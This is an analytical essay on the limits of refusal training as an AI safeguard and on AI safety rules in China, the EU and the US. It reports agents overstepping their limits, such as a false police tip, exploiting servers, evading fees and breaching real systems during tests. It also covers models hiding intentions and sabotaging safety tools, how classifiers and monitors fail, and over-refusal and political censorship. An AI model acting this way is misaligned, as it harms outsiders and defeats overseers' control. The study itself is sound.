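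UK AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for a capability before criminals can use it cheaply. A few months would be enough to repair some software, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Mistakes

Refusal training does not prevent most unintentional errors, because they occur when a model answers questions it has no reason to refuse. For example, a patient might ask a sensible question about two medicines and get a wrong answer.

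Tests of refusals can miss such errors. In OpenAI's experiment, the safety grade depended on whether an answer broke the content policy, so a mistaken answer about medicines could count as safe. Developers can teach a model to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge, but that requires different training and a test of factual accuracy. They could also train the model to refuse all medical questions, which would prevent some errors but deprive many people of good answers.

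### Agents that go too far

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models: running commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in its software, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web tool.

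Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. It used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the website gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the submission for more than two months.

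Nobody had asked Claude to deceive the police, so there was no harmful request to refuse. Anthropic believed the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the police would have had the same false lead whatever the model's intent.

Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude meets an obstacle and works around it instead of stopping. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Both users wanted help with an analysis, so a safeguard that checked only what the user wanted would have found nothing wrong.

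In principle, developers can extend refusal training to a model's own actions, teaching it to examine its next step and decline to take it. The model would have to distinguish technical faults, which it should try to fix, from restrictions, which it should respect. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone isn't sufficient, at least in the short term. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that, in its tests, blocked every case in the report. That is a weak test if the company designed the tools with those cases in mind, which seems likely.

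Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it had already reported worse ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

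The false instructions are only part of the explanation. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise wasn't a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity, which suggests such incidents are rare, although the company's first search had missed one of the four incidents.

UK AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, where it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of its 35 (3%). These numbers are small, and all the runs were cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations.

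The testers had switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards, as is normal for this kind of work. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused the exercise. A refusal would have prevented the harm by stopping the test, but it wouldn't help with an agent that oversteps while doing permitted work.

Newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

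### Models with aims of their own

In the four hacking incidents, the models seem to have been trying to finish their assigned work. Anthropic found that they pursued no goals beyond the exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide evidence. A model that pursues aims its developer did not intend is a different problem, because clearer instructions can't solve it.

Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its case studies include agents that altered records and hid a code change. Refusal training isn't designed to prevent this, because the user's request may be innocent and the visible answer may look fine. A model with hidden aims could also refuse every dangerous request and pass any test of refusals.

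An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 suggests that this worry is reasonable. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes how an experimental model, trained on real coding tasks, began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do this. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers had given the model information about how to cheat on its tasks, so the experiment is evidence that this can happen, not of how often it does.

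In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of such a disaster from the company's models as of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". They made that assessment before Mythos 5 and the incidents of 2026. They also noted that the company's safety policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with misuse by people.

Developers test separately for violations of their usage policies and for misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, reports a different set of tests for each. A regulator that looked only at the usage policy results would learn little about whether a model is misaligned.

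### What other safeguards add

A classifier is a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer, which can be dangerous even when the request looked innocent. In early 2025, Anthropic tested both together on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

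A refusal rate 0.38 percentage points higher means 3,800 more refusals per million requests. If ten requests in a million come from someone dangerous, nearly all of the extra refusals fall on harmless people. That may be acceptable for preventing an epidemic, but it would be harder to justify for minor harms.

Classifiers also have gaps. UK AISI points out that some cover only one kind of misuse, leaving other kinds much more accessible, and that a monitoring model can miss things if it is weaker than the model it monitors. In November 2026, UK AISI also published a case study in which the way testers chose their attacks could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable.

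Account monitoring lets a developer look for patterns over weeks and ban users. It is the most natural response to a harmful project split into harmless pieces, at least when one person requests all the pieces from the same company. It also requires the company to examine its customers' conversations, which many of them don't want.

Developers can also limit access by reserving a version with fewer safeguards for people they have vetted, such as security researchers, and by restricting who may train a model further. Vetting keeps out criminals but does not control what the agent does. UK AISI's testers were about as trustworthy as users can be, but Mythos 5 still affected outsiders.

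Developers can intervene earlier than any of these measures by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models because it doesn't rely on refusals, which users can strip out. UK AISI has seen early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precise the method can be. Someone might also give the model the missing information later.

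For agents, the most useful safeguards act on what the model does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In principle, this works whether the cause is a malicious user, an overeager agent or a model with its own aims. Sealed environments help in the same way if people set them up properly. Anthropic found several setup errors that its models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

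These measures do little to address unintentional errors. Catching those requires accuracy tests and people who check important answers. How much protection the layers together provide against deliberate misuse depends on whether a single attack can defeat several of them.

### How far the saw comparison goes

Like a saw brake, refusal training addresses part of the danger. Both can also act mistakenly, as when wet wood triggers the brake or a model refuses a nurse's question about overdoses. Some legitimate work requires switching them off, which leaves that work unprotected.

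If a saw brake passes the 3.5 millimetre test this year, an identical brake will pass next year, because the blade does not adapt to the brake. But people do look for ways past a model's refusals, and Davies stresses that their attacks become more sophisticated as the defences improve. A model that resisted every known attack on the day of its release may fail a month later without having changed. A regulator would therefore have to keep testing a model, even though it can test a saw design just once.

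The seat-belt interlock is a closer comparison in this respect, because drivers disconnected it on purpose. But each disconnection affected only one car, while someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can post the altered version online for anyone to use.

Refusals are least likely to stop the most determined people, who may also cause most of the harm. Suppose a model receives 10,000 casual requests with an expected harm of $100 each, and five from well-organised groups with an expected harm of $10 million each. If refusals stop 99% of the casual requests but only 10% of the groups' requests, they stop about 99% of all harmful requests but only about 12% of the expected harm ($6 million out of $51 million). Saw injuries also vary in severity, but no single injury is large enough to distort the average this much.

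Developers can adapt too, if they run the model on their own computers and can update it for everyone. For these models, how quickly a company finds and fixes a new weakness could matter as much as how well the model refused at release.

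## Do AI rules now require particular safeguards?

AI rules mostly don't require particular safeguards. Among the main rules in force in December 2026, China's come closest to requiring refusal training, because they set a minimum refusal rate. California requires companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol, and the European Union requires companies to mark AI-made content. But European and American state rules for the most capable models require developers to assess their own risks and choose their own safeguards. Refusal training alone would not satisfy any of these rules, although California's would probably let a developer use it as the only defence against misuse.

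### China's refusal test

China issued binding rules for public generative AI services in July 2023. Under the key article, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, quotes the article.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2024. The document requires a company to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then test the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the others. In a separate test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at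 least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 listed risks.

Press reports sometimes confuse the two tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) applied the 95% refusal rate to the 2,000-question bank, but a model is supposed to answer many of those questions safely.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. But the questions a model must answer mainly cover China's political system, culture, geography and history, and topics such as gender and health. The company doesn't have to include questions about chemistry or computer security, where needless refusals hinder professionals.

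The questions a model must refuse have similar gaps, since they need to cover only 17 of the 31 risks. Eight of these come under "socialist core values", which includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine are types of discrimination. The minimum is 20 questions for each risk, so terrorism and extremism, which share one entry, could account for as few as 20 of the 500 questions. Biological weapons and malware aren't on the list. TC260 mentioned them in 2024 only as dangers that companies should watch.

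A national standard based on this document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text still requires 90% of answers to be free of the listed risks, and it requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal content. The 95% and 5% figures are unchanged but carry less weight, because they are now in an appendix marked "for Reference". The "GB/T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, means that the whole standard is recommended rather than mandatory.

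The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to an unsafe model. In practice, the company has to train the model to give safe responses, though the standard doesn't prescribe how.

### How a recommended standard became compulsory in practice

Companies can't easily ignore the standard, because regulators use it when deciding whether a service may launch. TC260 told companies to assess themselves against its 2024 document and submit the assessment report when they filed. A company could use a different measure if it proved that the measure had "the same safety effect".

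Regulators also test the models. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that companies give the authorities test accounts before launch, and that several rounds of retraining may follow. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. It is effectively licensing if the authorities can keep a product off the market until they approve of its answers. The lawyers warned that the procedure kept changing and differed from one company to another.

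Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services in China by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Another 955 apps and functions that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration. In August 2024, the total for filed services was only 190. The regulator does not publish failed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

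Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that the regulator may take down services that haven't filed, especially if they are popular or produce illegal content. Prosecutors have also brought a criminal case against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornography that its AI generated. App stores must check that a service has complied before listing it, and TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple has added a page where developers submit their declarations.

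### Does the Chinese test make models safer?

The test gives companies a strong reason to train models to refuse requests, but much of what the models learn to refuse is political. There is little evidence about whether the test prevents serious physical harm, which it hardly measures.

Companies prepare for it. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions their model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and related topics. That is at least ten times the minimum in the standard. Euronews (2024) reported that the rules had led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. According to 9to5Mac, specialised agencies now help companies pass, much as tutors prepare students for an exam.

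Preparation can be legitimate, because refusal training is supposed to carry over from practice questions to new ones. The greater weakness is that a company writes its own assessment questions, so it can choose ones that its model handles well. The regulator's tests guard against this, but the regulator doesn't publish them.

Repeated attempts also make a test easier to pass. A model can answer 15 of 300 questions it should refuse and still reach a 95% refusal rate. A model whose true refusal rate is 93% would reach 95% about one time in ten. Over five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be around 40%.

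Even a true 95% refusal rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that detects the topic may refuse every version. But the test measures responses to undisguised requests, which refusal training already handles fairly well.

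*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against the Chinese requirements, using 2,303 questions in Chinese. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 gave compliant answers 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3. Anthropic probably did not train Claude for a Chinese compliance test, so ordinary safety training seems to be enough for most of it. Chinese models had their largest lead on constitutional questions and socialist core values, and the gap was smaller on commercial violations.

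Other results from the same experiment are somewhat more favorable to the standard. When the prompt gave the model a dangerous persona and ordered it not to refuse, compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% among Chinese models but from 88.6% to 61.4% among foreign ones. Chinese models apparently resist crude attacks better on the topics that the standard covers. But two stock instructions are a mild test compared with the UK AI Security Institute's attacks, which involve hours of expert work.

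AI models graded the answers in this study and matched the majority view of three legal experts on 98.8% of a 249-question sample. The experts agreed less with one another, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so what counts as compliant is partly a matter of opinion.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of censorship in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models identical political requests, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Help with organising a peaceful protest is no more dangerous in one country than another, so a safeguard against physical harm shouldn't depend on which country is named.

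Chinese models also refused more often when a request could lead to collective action, even in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who remove posts that could mobilise a crowd more readily than posts that only criticise. But the models were less selective than the censors and also refused some ordinary criticism, although they could distinguish it from organising. A company has good reason to be overcautious if it expects worse consequences for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal.

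Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models weren't the hardest to get around, so a high refusal rate is a poor measure of security. They add that their comparison can't show that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ in training data and design. They are right to be cautious, but the standard requires companies to test for refusals on exactly these subjects, and it would be surprising if this had no effect.

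China has shown that a government can get over a thousand AI services to meet a refusal requirement, which is useful to know when considering a similar test for weapons. But we can't tell how well a weapons test would work from the Chinese one, because a model could pass it without being asked about a pathogen.

### Suicide protocols and marks on AI-made content

California's SB 243 requires specific safeguards against a much narrower hazard. Since 1 January 2026, a company may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

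Training a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide wouldn't be enough to comply, because the company must also provide the referral and publish its protocol. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 sets no performance threshold like China's 95%, so a company could comply with a protocol that works in short conversations but fails in long ones. OpenAI admitted this weakness in its own safeguards on the day Adam Raine's parents sued. The protocol also does not have to address delusions like those in the Connecticut case unless the user talks about self-harm too.

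Article 50 of the EU's AI Act deals with a different problem, people mistaking AI-made content for the real thing. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output "in a machine-readable format" so that software can detect it. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the dates. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Polish technology magazine iMagazine reported that day, in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), that the duty had taken effect for these older systems.

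The extra four months came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, dates the law's adoption to 8 July 2026 and its entry into force to 27 July. The same law delayed most of the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are the AI Act's most detailed product rules, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

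The marking rule specifies the safeguard but not the technique. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines and that companies can follow a voluntary code. The rule is already affecting products. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that such watermarks make AI writing worse.

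Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help a developer satisfy this rule. Marking also doesn't stop a model from giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a poison, which work just as well with a watermark. It helps least against people who want to deceive, because they can reword a text or use an altered open-weight model that doesn't add a mark.

The Omnibus also added two prohibited practices to the AI Act. iMagazine describes a ban on intimate deepfakes that began on 2 December, and training an image model to refuse requests for them is an obvious step towards complying.

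### Rules that let developers choose

The rules for the most capable models are management-based. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), from the research group METR, summarises the European and Californian versions for people who work at AI companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them with New York's RAISE Act and several other bills. The RAISE Act takes effect in less than a month.

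| | EU Article 55 and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as California |
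| Hazards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; serious crimes by an AI acting on its own; loss of control | Much the same as California |
| Proof | Risk assessments and model evaluations, usually with outside evaluators | A published safety framework, and summaries of risks from internal use | A published framework, in more detail than California requires |
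| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

Under these laws, the duty to assess risk covers only a short list of disasters. In California, these are events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives patients bad advice about their medicines would normally fall outside all three laws, however many people it harmed one at a time.

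It is hard to say exactly which developers the American laws cover. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above California's computing threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more above the European one. The Californian count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and European law govern.

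Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article is deliberately vague about how to do this, and the details are in a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta hasn't, so it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

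Refusal training alone isn't enough under the code. The safety chapter lists it as one example of a suitable measure, along with others such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and requires safeguards to be robust against attacks such as jailbreaking. Evaluators should also get a version of the model with few or no refusals, if one exists and security allows, so they can find out what the model could do if someone broke its safeguards or stole it. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days to test the model.

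A developer normally has to use independent evaluators too. It can skip them if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified people. These exceptions are sensible, but a developer under pressure to release a model has an incentive to interpret them broadly.

The AI Office has been clarifying other parts of the code in meetings with the companies. Uuk describes a July 2026 meeting about clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if competitors release unsafe models. The Office said a company could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. Without that limit, each company could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others.

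California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models' weights and works with outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't specify which safeguards are good enough. A developer could apparently rely on refusal training alone to guard against misuse, if it disclosed this in its framework and followed the framework. It would still need to secure its weights and address the risk of losing control of a model, which refusal training doesn't do.

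The company's own promises are binding, and it can be fined for breaking one, so a strong promise is riskier than a vague one. But the law also penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break it by advertising its model's refusals as a complete defence against bioweapons when its own tests showed that experts could get past them in hours.

The incident rules also have gaps. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days if it involves death or injury from loss of control, an actual catastrophe, a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't count, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic didn't think the model was trying to deceive anyone.

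The first draft of New York's law included compulsory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections, but legislators removed both before the final version. California also added compulsory evaluations to SB 53 and then removed them. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in mid-2026, does require outside evaluators, and a pending Michigan bill would too.

### The shutdown switch California rejected

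In 2024, California nearly required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. The bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on the companies that supply computing power.

A shutdown switch is a different kind of partial safeguard from refusals. It could stop an agent that was doing damage on its developer's servers, whatever the cause of the misbehavior. It would not help once someone had obtained the recipe for a weapon. The final bill also required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, so a stolen or downloaded model would have kept running.

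Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection concerns which models a rule covers rather than which failure modes. It applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which also exempts smaller models, but SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes a shutdown requirement.

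### Has federal law overridden the states?

The federal government had not overridden state AI laws by June 2026, when CSIS's review ends, though the Trump administration had been trying to. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would replace the state laws.

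An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or California changes it. Developers can't be sure how long that will last, which gives them some reason to delay any expensive safeguard that only a state requires.

The administration came closer to requiring safety tests after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which future models with serious security implications would be released only after "they've been proven safe". The order issued in June lets companies choose whether to give the government access to their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to such tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI already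 had.

The government did impose one compulsory safeguard on 12 June, an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Restricting access by citizenship could keep a model from some foreign attackers, but it also shuts out foreign defenders and doesn't stop American criminals from using it.

### Enforcement in Europe and America

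European and American regulators have had much less time than China's to enforce their rules. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, a year after those developers' duties began. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. California's attorney general has been able to seek fines under SB 53 since January 2026.

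The size of the fines could matter more than the number of cases. The European maximum for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a company that size would barely notice the fine unless the state found hundreds of violations. It might worry more about the bad publicity from breaking a published promise.

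## Would mandated AI safeguards favour the largest developers?

Mandated safeguards would probably favour the largest developers a little. No company seems to own an AI safeguard that its rivals would have to license, the way SawStop held patents on its table-saw brake, and published estimates of compliance costs are tiny compared with a leading developer's budget. A rule that open-weight developers couldn't meet, however much they spent, would be a greater danger to competition.

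### Patents and private data

SawStop's patents let it exclude a rival whose saw worked differently but just as well. Nothing similar seems to have happened with refusal training. Developers have published the main methods, and companies in China have filed more than a thousand AI services under rules that in practice require refusals. That would have been very difficult if one firm controlled the technique, although many of those services probably share a few underlying models. A patent could still cause trouble if a rule specified a newer method, such as a particular watermark. California's refiners discovered Unocal's patents only after the state had written its gasoline standard, but a similar problem with AI safeguards is still conjecture.

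Private data is a more realistic source of advantage. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees far more attempted misuse than a start-up, and can train its safeguards on those attempts. A newcomer would struggle to collect prompts comparable to those from ChatGPT that OpenAI used to test its safe-completions. But developers can also generate attacks automatically, as Anthropic did to test its classifiers, or pay experts to invent them. Nobody knows how much worse a safeguard is without private data.

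Companies could share what they know about attacks. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so a government agency or private body would have to pass the information between them. A mandate that set up such an exchange could leave small developers better protected than they are now.

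### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate, which covers the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. Adding up its figures gives the following costs.

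| Computing used in training (operations) | Investment per model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model takes 33 times the investment of the smallest, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. The developer of the smallest model therefore spends a share of its investment on compliance that is about 19 times as large. Fixed costs favour big companies this way in most industries. Still, a cost of 1.34% of investment is unlikely to decide which developers survive.

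The Future Society used these figures to argue for stricter rules, but a critic of regulation reached similarly small numbers. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, asked several chatbots how long a company would need to comply with the RAISE Act as then drafted. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Asking chatbots is a poor way to measure costs, but even at $200 an hour, the highest answer comes to $562,000, or 0.11% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. That draft required regular outside audits, which legislators later removed.

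Official estimates of compliance costs may well be too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, discusses a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups objected that this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart notes that agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgment for such figures.

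Even the industry's estimates of compliance costs are small for a company training a frontier model. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

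These estimates mostly cover testing and paperwork. They leave out the cost of running safeguards, which can be much larger. Anthropic's classifiers added about 24% to computing costs. That cost grows with use, so a company with a tenth of the traffic pays roughly a tenth as much, and large companies gain little advantage. Building and updating the classifiers does favour large companies, because the work is much the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million.

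The effect of delay is harder to estimate. The 20 business days that the EU's code recommends for outside testing could ruin a start-up that is running out of money, but they also use up part of the market leader's lead, which may last only a few months.

### Exemptions and free tools

Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can exempt small firms, and the American states have largely done this. JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes that affiliates' revenue counts towards California's $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company is not exempt. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on computing, but *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) describes an agreement to use revenue instead. As they stand, neither law is likely to do a start-up serious harm.

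The European threshold protects smaller companies less because it depends on computing alone. Ball points out that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. The Future Society estimated that a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations required an investment of €234 million in 2023. If that fell by half every year, it would be about €29 million by the end of 2026. The European AI Office can reduce this problem because, as METR (2026) notes, it may exempt a model above the threshold.

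Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation on the company instead, for example on its annual spending on AI research. They expect only five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. This would spare small developers more reliably, but any exemption for them carries a safety risk. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and probably used less computing power than the usual American threshold. A small developer could likewise build a dangerous model on a modest budget.

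Small developers can also use safeguards that other companies have built. Anyone can download safety classifiers from Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy a developer gives it, so a start-up can adapt it without training its own classifier.

These tools make it much cheaper to meet a basic requirement, such as recognising a user who may be suicidal. They are less likely to satisfy a rule that safeguards must withstand hours of expert attack, because an attacker can download the same classifier and practise against it in private. The start-up would also still have to test the combined system.

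### Outside evaluators

A shortage of evaluators is a plausible barrier because several governments want to require their use at the same time, and Illinois already does. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require a form of third-party audit. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

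Assessments would require a moderate amount of work. If ten developers each need three assessments a year, each assessment covers four hazards, and each hazard takes a specialist team 20 business days, the total is 2,400 team-days a year, enough for about ten full-time teams. Finding people who can do the work is difficult because developers and government institutes want to hire the same experts. Large companies could reserve the best teams with long contracts, and an evaluator that depends on two or three rich clients has a reason to please them.

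A shortage would also push up prices. The Future Society's estimate of about €100,000 to €410,000 for an outside evaluation assumed a mature market, when academics and non-profits were still doing most of the work. The EU code's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator spares small firms the wait but also weakens the safeguard. Any shortage of evaluators should ease as more people enter the field, whereas a patent holder can keep competitors out for 20 years.

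### Who is trying to shape the rules?

AI companies are spending heavily to influence regulation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is about ten times the highest estimate of what a year's compliance with the RAISE Act would cost, though Meta also lobbies on many issues besides AI. The companies will have further opportunities to influence regulation, since a new state office can write detailed rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

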